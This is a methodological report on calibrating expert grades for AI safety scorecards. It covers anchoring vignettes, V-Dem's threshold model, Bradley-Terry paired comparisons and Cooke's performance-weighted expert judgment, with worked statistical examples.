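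Many-facet Rasch models are a simpler, related method that testing organisations use to adjust marks for strict and lenient examiners. In the basic version, each rater has a single severity figure that moves all the thresholds up or down together, and each criterion has a difficulty figure. This would capture the difference between Reviewers 1 and 2, but not a reviewer who avoids both ends of the scale. The basic version also treats all raters as equally reliable. It doesn't need vignettes if raters score enough of the same real companies, because their severity can be compared on those companies.

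The simpler model suits small panels. With seven reviewers, nine companies and five levels, the full model estimates 44 quantities from 63 scores: four thresholds and an error size for each reviewer, and a position for each company. A basic Rasch model for one criterion estimates about 20 (seven severities, nine positions and four shared thresholds). Vignettes help with either model. If all seven reviewers scored four vignettes, the analyst would have 28 more scores and only four more quantities to estimate.

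### Two assumptions and how they fail

The correction requires two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that each rater applies the same thresholds to vignettes as to real cases. If Reviewer 1 is harder on real companies than on fictional ones, the vignettes will understate how strict Reviewer 1 is.

Vignette equivalence means that all raters take a vignette to describe the same level of quality. One reviewer might imagine Birch's outside laboratory as a respected institute, and another as a consultancy that depends on Birch for work. They would then be scoring different developers, but the correction would adjust their scores as if one reviewer were stricter than the other.

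Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, tested both assumptions on older people in England, who rated their own cognition and mobility, along with three vignettes for each. The data also included memory tests and walking speed. To test equivalence, the researchers checked whether different groups saw the same gap between one vignette and another. To test response consistency, they compared the thresholds people used for the vignettes with those implied by their self-ratings and objective results.

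Both assumptions failed for both kinds of health, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for cognition. Yet more than 93% of respondents had ranked the vignettes consistently with the intended order, so a correct order is weak evidence that people understand vignettes in the same way.

The correction also lowered the correlation between the self-ratings and the objective measures, from 0.508 to 0.459 for cognition and from 0.421 to 0.401 for mobility. The drops are small, but the correction should have raised the correlations.

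Response consistency failed among people under 65 without a job, who reported more difficulty with cognition than their test scores suggested but did not judge the vignettes as harshly. Bago d'Uva and colleagues had expected this, because people out of work may have social or financial reasons to report poor health. A reviewer who advises an AI company, or campaigns against it, could likewise grade that company by a different standard than they apply to the vignettes, and the vignettes would not reveal it.

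*Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015), a much larger study, found more problems with equivalence than with response consistency. It examined World Health Organization surveys of 52,388 people in ten countries and a survey of 4,528 Americans, and rejected equivalence for every set of vignettes. Samples this large can reveal trivial differences, but these were often large, with respondents in different countries placing the same pain vignette one, two or even three standard deviations apart. Response consistency mostly held for eyesight and mobility, the only two areas where the researchers could test it.

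The vignettes probably failed because their details meant different things in different places. Some described eyesight by whether a person could read a newspaper, which is a poor guide where many people can't read. Others mentioned pain from using a computer. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* also found violations of both assumptions when comparing eight African and Asian countries, but equivalence held within some of them.

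Experts who grade AI companies have more in common than random samples of Ghanaians and Dutch people do, but their backgrounds still differ. *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* warns that people who have had a health problem may rate vignettes about it differently. Similarly, a reviewer who has run safety tests inside a company may know how little anyone can do in a week, and so think less of Birch than other reviewers do.

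Vignettes seem to work better for narrow concepts with details that people can count. Bago d'Uva and colleagues point to a study of drinking whose vignettes stated how many drinks a person had in a night. In that study, the correction did bring self-reports closer to an objective measure. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, tried pictures instead of text. The pictures appeared to improve response consistency, but it was still difficult to get different groups to interpret them the same way.

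### Experts who rate democracies

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) is the fullest application of these methods to expert ratings. More than 4,200 experts have contributed, and about five usually rate each country and year on a given question. One question asks how far a country is free from political killings, from 0 (killings are systematic) to 4 (there are none). Levels 1 to 3 mean that this freedom is "weakly", "somewhat" or "mostly" respected. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) points out that one expert's "somewhat" may be another's "mostly".

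Most V-Dem experts rate only one country. If the experts on Norway were stricter than the experts on Peru, their scores alone would not show it. V-Dem therefore asks some experts, called bridge coders, to rate a second country over a long period. Others, called lateral coders, rate several extra countries for a single year, usually 2012. Since 2016, V-Dem has also used vignettes that name no country or year, so any expert can score them without special knowledge. Each vignette describes a case near the boundary between two levels, where a slightly stricter expert would choose the lower one.

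V-Dem's model estimates separate thresholds for each expert and gives more weight to experts whose errors seem smaller. When an expert has scored few of the same cases as others, the model assumes that the expert's thresholds are close to the average for experts on the same country, and that each country's average is close to the world average.

The model's estimates sometimes differ noticeably from simple averages. For political killings in the Netherlands, the average scores had such wide margins of error that the range for the Nazi occupation overlapped with the range for every other period, whereas the model's estimates are clearly worse for the occupation. The model also produces much narrower margins for Germany in the early twentieth century, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from unreliable experts or different thresholds.

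V-Dem also found that experts' standards depend on what they are used to. Specialists on the nineteenth century also rated 1900 to 1920, so the project could compare their scores with those of experts on the modern period. Many of the historical specialists gave higher scores for the same years, probably because earlier governments had been worse. The vignettes and individual thresholds could not fully correct this with so little data, so V-Dem adjusts the model's starting estimates by the average gap between the groups.

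AI reviewers' standards may shift in a similar way. Someone who remembers when few companies published a safety framework may be more impressed by one than a newcomer who has always seen them. If the same reviewers scored the same vignettes in each edition of a scorecard, a change in the average score would show that their standards had changed. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* adds that if the average stays the same but individual scores move up and down, the vignettes themselves are unreliable.

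Some of V-Dem's results depend heavily on assumptions. In an earlier version of the model, the Netherlands' estimate fell in 2013 and 2014, even though those were the only years for which every expert had given the country the top score. Because the model had too few links to other countries, it pulled the estimate towards the middle. V-Dem now starts from the experts' average scores and moves away from them where the data justify it. When there are few links between experts, the corrected score may therefore be little more than their average score.

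Marquardt and Pemstein (2018) argue in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* for threshold models over simple averages, which can be inaccurate when experts use the scale differently. Both researchers helped develop V-Dem's model. No independent record of the quality of democracy exists to check the model against, so Pemstein and colleagues rely partly on whether the estimates look right to people who know the history.

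The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised a more basic objection in 2024. Expert ratings show democracy declining worldwide, but the pair found little sign of this in more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections. They suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic. Threshold models offer limited protection against this, because experts could become more pessimistic about real countries without changing how they score fictional ones. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that their model largely leaves out biases other than differences in thresholds.

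### Vignettes for an AI scorecard

No AI risk scorecard appears to have used anchoring vignettes, though some projects use related techniques. Saeri and colleagues attached concrete examples to the levels of their severity scale, and the psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses discussed practice cases beforehand, but neither group used scores for fictional cases to correct the scores for real ones. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) describes a way to turn language models' written survey answers into scores by comparing them with a statement for each point on the scale. Statements in natural language worked much better than formal survey jargon, so vignettes should probably use natural language too.

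Vignettes would help a scorecard more when its results depend on how strict the reviewers are. If all seven reviewers grade all nine companies in the AI Safety Index, one harsh reviewer lowers every company's average by about the same amount and hardly changes the ranking. Strictness matters more when reviewers grade different companies, when the panel changes between editions, or when a buyer or regulator compares a grade with a pass mark. Paired comparisons avoid the scale, but someone who needs a pass mark still has to know what the levels mean. A reader learns more about a company's outside testing from seeing it placed between the Birch and Cedar vignettes than from seeing a C+.

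A scorecard would need a separate set of vignettes for each quality it measures, because the correction requires vignettes that can be ordered from worse to better on one dimension. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* used four vignettes for a five-point scale, one for each boundary between levels. At that rate, the six domains of the AI Safety Index would need 24 fictional cases in addition to the 54 real domain grades. King and colleagues found that two or three well-chosen vignettes provided much of the benefit. The fictional developers should be close in quality to the real companies, since two with nearly perfect records would reveal little about how reviewers separate a C from a D.

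A vignette should state facts, such as how many weeks testers had and who could publish the results. A phrase like "robust outside testing" would bring back the vagueness that vignettes are supposed to remove. A vignette should also resemble the evidence reviewers see for real companies. A reviewer who has read 40 pages about a real company, some of them contradictory, may be more cautious than one who has read three tidy sentences about the fictional company Cedar. One solution is to write the fictional cases as short evidence files, with a few gaps and conflicting reports.

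Realistic details may also lead reviewers to recognise a real company behind the fictional one. V-Dem can draw on thousands of country and year combinations, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and the reviewers know them well. A fictional developer that calls its framework a "responsible scaling policy" would make many of them think of Anthropic. They might then score Anthropic's reputation, and reviewers who made different guesses would be scoring different companies.

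Vignette writers can reduce this risk by combining features from several companies and changing details that don't affect the quality in question. After the scoring, they should ask each reviewer whether a vignette brought a real company to mind. If several reviewers name the same company, the writers should replace the vignette. But a developer unlike any real company may be so implausible that reviewers apply different standards to it.

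A panel of seven is too small for the statistical tests that Bago d'Uva and colleagues used on more than a thousand people. Having reviewers think aloud as they score a draft vignette would be more practical. An assumption about Birch's laboratory would probably come up within minutes, and adding a sentence to the vignette could settle it.

### Strictness and values

Vignettes can help distinguish reviewers who apply different thresholds from reviewers who hold different values, but they can't settle a disagreement about values. Suppose one fictional developer has excellent defences against fraud but no plan for losing control of its models, and another has an excellent plan for losing control but no defences against fraud. Reviewers who disagree about which danger is worse will rank the two differently. Stretching or shifting a scale never changes the order of the cases on it, so no correction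 for strictness can reconcile these rankings.

A threshold model might even hide the disagreement. It has no independent record of which expert is right, so it estimates each expert's reliability mainly from how well their scores fit with everyone else's. If five reviewers care most about fraud and two care most about losing control, the model may estimate low reliability for the two and give their scores less weight. This could have happened to the psychiatrist who scored 92% of responses as 2.

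A reviewer's strictness can reflect their values. They may give every company a low grade because the stakes are so high that even Cedar's precautions seem inadequate. Adjusting their scores to match the other reviewers' would make the companies easier to compare, but it would also remove their opinion that none of the companies is safe enough.

Researchers can collect the two kinds of judgment separately. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) used vignettes to learn how people interpreted a life satisfaction scale, and a separate decision task to learn how they valued different positions on it. Reviewers filling in a scorecard could place each company relative to the vignettes, then say which of the fictional developers they would allow to release a model. Two reviewers might agree that a company falls between Birch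 and Cedar but set different minimum standards for release, one at Birch and the other at Cedar.

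## Paired comparisons as an independent check on rubric scores

A paired comparison asks only which of two items has more of some quality, so reviewers have no scale to use differently. Suppose a strict reviewer gives two companies a D and a C, and a generous reviewer gives them a B and an A. Both would still say that the second company manages risk better. A statistical model can turn many such choices into a score for every company, and the publisher of a scorecard can check whether these scores rank the companies in the same order as the rubric.

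### From choices to scores

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the method in 1927. He assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone considers it, and that these impressions form a bell curve around the item's true position. When two items are close together, the weaker one sometimes makes the stronger impression. The share of people who choose each item therefore shows how far apart the two are. He applied the method to crimes by asking students which of two was more serious.

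In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model with a simpler formula. If a and b are the scores of companies A and B,

probability that a reviewer prefers A to B = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

The gap a − b is then the logarithm of the odds that a reviewer prefers A. If five of seven reviewers prefer A, the odds are 5 to 2 and the estimated gap is ln(5/2), or about 0.92. This is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.72 to 2.56. If the companies were equally good and reviewers chose at random, the seven reviewers would still split 5–2 or more unevenly 45% of the time.

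Suppose the reviewers also prefer B to C by 5 to 2. Even if nobody compares A with C, the model can add the two gaps to get 1.83, which implies that 86% of reviewers would prefer A to C. Thurstone's model gives 87%. Yamasaki (2026) explains in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* that the two models differ only in the curve that converts a gap into a probability.

If the reviewers do compare A with C, the model looks for the three scores that best fit all 21 choices. These are the scores at which each company's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose six of the seven reviewers prefer A to C. A then has 11 wins, B has 7 and C has 3. Scores usually average zero, so B is at 0, and A and C are at d and −d. For A, the expected wins equal the actual wins when

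7 × [eᵈ / (eᵈ + 1) + e²ᵈ / (e²ᵈ + 1)] = 11,

which gives d ≈ 0.91. At these scores the model expects 4.98 reviewers to prefer A to B and 6.02 to prefer A to C, almost exactly the real numbers. If only five reviewers had preferred A to C, the choices would not have fitted a single scale so neatly. The model would have compromised with d ≈ 0.62, and would have expected 4.6 reviewers to prefer A to B and 5.4 to prefer A to C.

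### Whether comparing improves judgment

Most of the evidence on paired comparisons comes from schools, where examiners compare students' essays instead of marking them. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, used 150 essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds. Sixteen examiners had compared random pairs, with each essay appearing in about 13 comparisons. Another 17 markers had marked every essay out of 40.

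Benton and Gallacher also turned the marks into comparisons. For each pair of essays an examiner had compared, they took the marks that one marker had given both and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They then checked how well each method's scores correlated with the students' other English results.

| Method | Correlation with supervised coursework | Correlation with English literature results |
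|---|---|---|
| One mark | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average of two marks | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Real comparisons | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons reconstructed from marks | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The reconstructed comparisons did about as well as the real ones, so putting two essays side by side didn't improve the examiners' judgment. The advantage over a single mark came from combining many judgments and from a model that removes differences in how strict the examiners were. The comparisons took about 24 minutes of examiners' time per essay, whereas two marks took about 14.

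When every reviewer for an AI scorecard grades every company, the scorecard already combines several judgments, and differences in strictness mostly cancel out of the ranking. Paired comparisons would be more useful for testing the rubric's criteria, level numbers and weights, because reviewers don't use these when they compare two companies directly. The publisher could also derive comparisons from each reviewer's existing grades. If the derived comparisons ranked the companies in the same order as the published averages but new comparisons didn't, differences in strictness could not explain the mismatch.

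People without specialist knowledge can also produce useful comparisons. Carlson and Montgomery (2017), in *A Pairwise Comparison Framework for Fast, Flexible, and Reliable Human Coding*, had online workers read pairs of US Senate campaign advertisements and say which was more negative about a candidate. The workers made 9,489 comparisons of 935 advertisements, about 2% of all possible pairs. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, report that the resulting scale correlated at 0.85 with scores that experts gave the advertisements directly.

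Licht and colleagues then tested whether language models also do better with comparisons, using open models from 2024. Comparisons worked better than asking for a score from 1 to 9, partly because the models' scores clustered on certain numbers, with one model giving most advertisements either a 1 or an 8. But the researchers got even better results by averaging the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. For one of the largest models, these averages correlated at 0.92 with the human scale for advertisements, while the model's comparisons correlated at 0.87. This is a strong result for direct scoring because the human scale itself came from comparisons.

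Models may be worse at comparing vaguer qualities. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, asked 12 open models which of two arguments was better in logic, persuasiveness or helpfulness in resolving a disagreement. The models rarely changed their answers when asked again, but the best model's kappa with human judgments was only 0.49. Only one person had judged each pair, so human error may explain some of the disagreement.

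### Scale separation reliability

Researchers usually report the reliability of a comparison scale as its scale separation reliability (SSR), the estimated share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items:

SSR = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores.

If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a typical standard error of 0.8, SSR is (4 − 0.64) / 4 = 0.84. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons from several fields and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. It also found that SSR is a reasonable stand-in for agreement between raters if researchers require at least 0.8 rather than the usual 0.7.

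SSR can be far too high when software chooses the pairs adaptively. Adaptive software avoids obvious comparisons by matching items that have done about equally well so far. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays. But *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce an SSR above 0.8 from random data.

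Suppose, for example, that all the essays are equally good and judges choose at random. After three rounds, about an eighth of the essays will have won every time by luck. The software then pairs these essays with each other, and the winners get credit for beating opponents that look strong. They rarely meet an essay that has been losing, so their luck is unlikely to be discovered.

The 150 English essays show the same problem in real data. When a separate group of examiners compared the essays using adaptive pairing, SSR was 0.97, against 0.72 for random pairs. Yet the adaptive scores predicted the students' other results slightly less well than the random-pair scores did. The adaptive scores' correlations were 0.51 with coursework and 0.58 with literature. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, which is favorable to the method, acknowledges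 the problem with the adaptive algorithm.

Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022) note in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* that SSR can also be too high when raters disagree about what they are judging or when the real differences between items are small. They recommend at least 41 comparisons per item, about four times the ten that Kinnear and colleagues recommend. Ten may be enough to make the scores reliable, but it takes more to be confident that SSR isn't overstating their reliability.

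### A test for a scorecard

The nine companies in the AI Safety Index make 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. If seven reviewers judge every pair, they make 252 choices, and each company appears in 56 of them. That is more than either guideline requires, and adaptive pairing is unnecessary.

The question should match what the rubric is meant to measure. For example, reviewers might judge which of two companies' practices do more to prevent serious harm from their models. They should see the same evidence as the people who applied the rubric, but not the grades or totals. They would read all nine files first, then compare the pairs in random order. If they can declare a tie, the analyst can count it as one win for each company, as Ocampo and colleagues did.

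The calculation fails if a company wins or loses every comparison, because no finite score is extreme enough to fit the data. This could easily happen if all seven reviewers agree on which company is worst. Analysts usually deal with it by adding a small penalty that pulls extreme scores towards the middle.

The 252 choices contain less information than 252 independent choices would, because a reviewer who has settled on an order for the nine companies will make all 36 choices accordingly. The data may amount to little more than seven rankings. The model treats every choice as independent, so SSR can be high even if another seven reviewers would have produced quite a different order. For example, if the companies' scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 and standard errors of about 0.4, SSR would be 0.93.

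A better check is to split the reviewers into groups of three and four, calculate scores for each group separately, and correlate the results. The analyst can average the correlation over all 35 possible splits. If the average is ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the full panel's reliability as roughly 2ρ / (1 + ρ), so 0.70 would become 0.82.

The analyst can then compare the new scores with the rubric totals. Errors in either set of scores lower the correlation between them, and the highest correlation to expect is

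√(reliability of the comparison scores × reliability of the rubric scores).

In the essay study, the comparison scores correlated with the average marks at 0.80. Benton and Gallacher point out that the comparisons had a reliability of only 0.72, so the correlation could have been at most about 0.85 even if the average marks were perfectly reliable. They conclude that the two methods measured essentially the same skills. For an AI scorecard, if the two methods had reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.72, the maximum correlation would be 0.78. With only nine companies, though, an observed correlation of 0.80 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.29 to 0.96.

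The pairs on which the two methods conflict may be more informative than the correlation. Suppose one company scores higher on the rubric than another, but six of the seven reviewers prefer the second. The rubric may omit something important, such as whether thieves could steal the company's models, or give too much weight to published policies. The reviewers could also be reacting to a recent scandal. If the reviewers write a one-sentence reason for each choice, the publisher can look for an explanation without asking them to justify their choices afterwards.

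Some conflicts will occur by chance. If reviewers chose at random, about 16 of the 36 pairs would split 5–2 or more unevenly, and four or five would split at least 6–1. A few narrow conflicts therefore don't justify rewriting a rubric. The case for rewriting it would be stronger if the same criterion appeared in the reasons for several conflicts.

When rubric scores and a comparison scale disagree, the comparison scale may be the one that is wrong. Licht and colleagues examined pairs of survey answers about immigration that a language model's scores and the human comparison scale ranked very differently. Four people judged a sample of these pairs again and mostly agreed with the model's scores, although two of the four had worked on the paper.

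If the rubric and the comparisons agree, the rubric's criteria, level numbers and weights together rank the companies in the same order as experts do when they consider each company as a whole. This would be a good answer to the complaint that the weights are arbitrary, but it would not show that the experts are right about which companies are safer.

Agreement between the rubric scores and the paired comparisons is weaker evidence if the same experts produce both. They may remember their grades and want to be consistent, and a false belief about a company would affect both results. The publisher could recruit 14 experts and randomly assign seven to the rubric and seven to the comparisons. If it can find only seven, they should make the comparisons first and apply the rubric several weeks later. Even separate panels may make the same errors, because they rely on the same evidence about the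 companies.

Paired comparisons are particularly open to bias from a company's reputation. Many experts could choose between Anthropic and xAI without opening either company's file, whereas a rubric at least makes them look for evidence on each criterion. Benton and Gallacher cite an earlier study in which judges comparing videos of a speaking test were influenced by the candidates' personalities, looks and nationalities. Removing company names would help a little, but reviewers would still recognise many of the companies. The publisher could also record how long reviewers spend on the files, to check whether they had time to read them. Benton and Gallacher did a similar check on a report that examiners can compare essays in 23 seconds. At that speed, examiners would have had to read essays as long as those in Benton and Gallacher's study at almost 3,000 words a minute.

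### Attempts to rank AI harms

Experts could also compare types of harm in pairs, but no published study appears to have used this method for a full set of AI risks. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts instead estimated the severity of each risk separately under two scenarios, one of which assumed that organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address AI risks. Paired comparisons would also need to specify a scenario. Otherwise, two experts could choose different risks only because they expected different efforts to prevent them.

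In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) start by ranking nine groups by how severe it would be for AI to harm them, with artists at the bottom, workers in the middle and the general public at the top. The researchers call this ranking illustrative and did not collect comparisons to support it. They then score each type of harm by which groups it affected in a database of AI incidents. Political and economic harms score highest, at 0.85 out of 1, physical harms score 0.73, and financial and business harms score lowest, at 0.51.

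This order concerns who suffers a harm, not how badly. An accident that kills a worker counts for less than one that mildly inconveniences the general public. Vei and colleagues also say that their score needs only the order of the groups, without any assumption about the distances between them. But the formula works out to

(average rank of the affected groups − 0.5) / 9,

and averaging ranks treats every step between groups as equal.

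Small changes to the order of the groups make little difference to the results. When Vei and colleagues randomly swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, the rankings of harms still correlated at 0.97 or higher with one another. But with larger changes, the score for physical harms can range from 0.13 to 0.86. Paired comparisons could replace the assumed order with one based on experts' judgments, and would also estimate the distances between groups.

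Two other studies come closer to paired comparisons. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, with an example prompt at each end of the scale. A researcher could therefore convert each person's ratings into comparisons, as Benton and Gallacher did with marks. People disagreed more about prompts of medium and high harm, which suggests that they would also split more evenly when comparing these prompts.

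*ManagerBench* (2025) asked people to judge which of two options was more harmful to humans. In the practice example, a messaging app sends notifications either late at night or during the day. But people compared options only within the same scenario, and without links between scenarios the results can't form a single scale. People also rated whether an option was somewhat, moderately or much more harmful, which brings back differences in how they use a rating scale.

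### Circular preferences, cost and the missing zero

Risk has several dimensions, so a careful reviewer's choices may not fit any single order. Suppose three companies rank as follows:

| Company | Preventing fraud | Preventing loss of control | Protecting models from theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A reviewer who picks whichever company is ahead on two of the three dimensions will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If all seven reviewers do this, every company has seven wins and seven losses, so the model gives all three the same score. A reader would conclude that the reviewers could not tell the companies apart, even though all seven agreed on every comparison.

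The analyst can count such circles in each reviewer's choices. Nine companies form 84 groups of three, and random answers would make about 21 of them circular. A reviewer with two or three circles is fairly consistent, while one with 15 is either careless or torn between dimensions. Asking about each dimension separately would mostly solve the problem of being torn, but with three dimensions it would raise the number of choices from 252 to 756, and someone would again have to decide how to weight the dimensions.

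The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. The 24 risks in the Delphi study make 276 pairs, so seven reviewers would make 1,932 choices if each judged every pair. They don't each need to judge every pair, though. Ten comparisons per risk would take 120 choices in total, and 41 per risk would take 492.

A comparison scale also has no zero point. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change any of the probabilities. Nine reckless companies could receive the same scores as nine careful ones. If every company improved equally from one year to the next, the scale would not show it.

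Adding Cedar, the fictional developer from the vignettes that delays release until it has fixed any serious problems, would give the comparisons a fixed reference point. There would then be 45 pairs and 315 choices. The results would show which real companies reviewers consider better than Cedar. If Cedar's file stayed the same each year, they would also give some indication of whether the companies were improving. Someone would still have to decide whether Cedar's precautions are good enough.

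## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Experts can give a company the same grade, rank it the same way in paired comparisons, and still all be wrong about it. Seed questions test accuracy more directly, because the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which scores each expert on a set of seed questions and gives better scorers more weight in the panel's estimates. Analysts have used it for nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets and other subjects with little usable data.

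### Calibration, information and weights

Experts answer every question by giving their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of lying below the first number, a 50% chance of lying below the second, and a 5% chance of lying above the third. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef in 2016, and 200 contained Salmonella. If an expert had answered 50, 150 and 400, the true value would have fallen between 150 and 400, the third of the four intervals that these numbers mark out.

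If an expert's percentages are right, the four intervals should catch 5, 45, 45 and 5% of the true values in the long run. The calibration score tests whether they do. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formula. For N seeds, if s₁ to s₄ are the observed shares and p₁ to p₄ the expected ones,

statistic = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)],

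where an empty interval adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose percentages were right would get a statistic at least this large by bad luck. Analysts read it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

With ten seeds, the expected counts are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. An overconfident expert whose true values fall 2, 3, 2 and 3 across the intervals gets

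2 × [2 ln(2/0.5) + 3 ln(3/4.5) + 2 ln(2/4.5) + 3 ln(3/0.5)] = 10.62,

which gives a calibration score of 0.014. An expert with 1, 4, 4 and 1 gets a statistic of 0.89 and a score of 0.83, the highest possible with ten seeds. Catching every true value between the 5th and 95th percentiles (0, 5, 5, 0) earns only 0.55, because one miss in ten is what the expert promised.

The chi-square curve is only approximate with so few questions. Adding up the exact probabilities gives the overconfident expert 0.010 instead of 0.014. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) acknowledge that the approximation isn't very good for small sets of seed questions and can detect only large differences between experts. They add that the differences usually are large.

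An expert could avoid surprises by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. The analyst sets a background range wide enough to hold every expert's answers and the true value, with a margin at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of that range that the expert's four intervals cover, and the analyst treats all values in the range as equally likely to begin with,

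information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

averaged over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the answer 30, 50, 70 scores 0.55 and the answer 40, 50, 60 scores 1.15. Halving the range roughly doubles the score, whether or not the expert is right.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off α:

weight = calibration × information if calibration ≥ α, otherwise 0.

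The table shows three imaginary experts before any cut-off.

| Expert | True values in each interval | Typical answer | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 30, 50, 70 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 93% |
| B | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 40, 50, 60 | 0.014 | 1.15 | 0.016 | 3% |
| C | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10, 50, 90 | 0.55 | 0.037 | 0.020 | 4% |

B gets the best information score for giving narrow ranges, but that doesn't make up for being wrong so often. In real panels, calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands and information scores by much less, so the weights depend mostly on calibration.

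To set the cut-off, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting weighted combination as if it were an expert, and keeps the cut-off whose combination scores best. Any cut-off above 0.014 would remove expert B. According to Cooke, the method needs a cut-off so that, in the long run, experts get the most weight by stating their true beliefs. Someone who shades their answers to move the panel towards a result they favour should lose influence.

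The model averages the experts' probabilities rather than their percentiles. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the percentiles gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider unlikely. For the ground beef question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to the true value of 200. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, warns that a few experts' single-number forecasts are so far off that the average may never stabilize, however many experts join the panel.

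### Performance weights against equal weights

Most experts do badly on seed questions. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields, and about three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status, so reputation is little help in finding the experts who do well.

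Whether a panel should weight its members by their scores is more contentious. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies on the same seeds used to set the weights. This test favors performance weights, because they were chosen to fit those seeds. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, at least that many wins would occur 21% of the time.

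*Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) set performance weights using half of each study's seed questions and tested them on the other half. The performance weights did better in 20 of 26 tests, a result with a probability of about 0.1% if the methods are equally good. The 26 tests came from only 13 studies, so they are less independent than this calculation assumes.

Cooke also argued, in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013), that removing one seed at a time is unfair to performance weights. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert looks better and gets four times the second's weight, so the combined chance of tails drops to 32%. The analyst then tests this forecast on the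 removed tail. The same thing happens with each toss, because removing an answer always favours whoever got it wrong. The objection is sound, so Clemen's 9 of 14 probably understates the advantage of performance weights.

Later tests used larger samples. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible way of dividing the seed questions between setting the weights and testing them, and found that performance weights did better in 45 of 62 studies. Colson and Cooke set weights on 80% of the seed questions in their 33 studies and tested them on the rest, and performance weights did better in 26. Cooke and colleagues extended this test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. But two other researchers who used Clemen's method found a significant advantage across 28 studies, and then no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of the pair's figures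 differ greatly from those in the original studies.

Performance weights do better than equal weights overall because they produce narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43 on new questions, against 0.54 for equal weights, but their ranges were much more informative. Both scores are respectable, since a perfectly calibrated source would average about 0.5. A planner choosing where to spend a limited budget might accept slightly worse calibration for a much narrower range, but a regulator who mainly fears that the true value will fall outside the range might not.

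The tests have other limits. When a study has ten seeds, the 80% split leaves only two for checking the result. Performance weights can also do much worse than equal weights, as in a study of surgical procedures where equal weights did better no matter how many seeds were used to set the performance weights. Cooke, who invented the method, also co-wrote several of the favourable tests.

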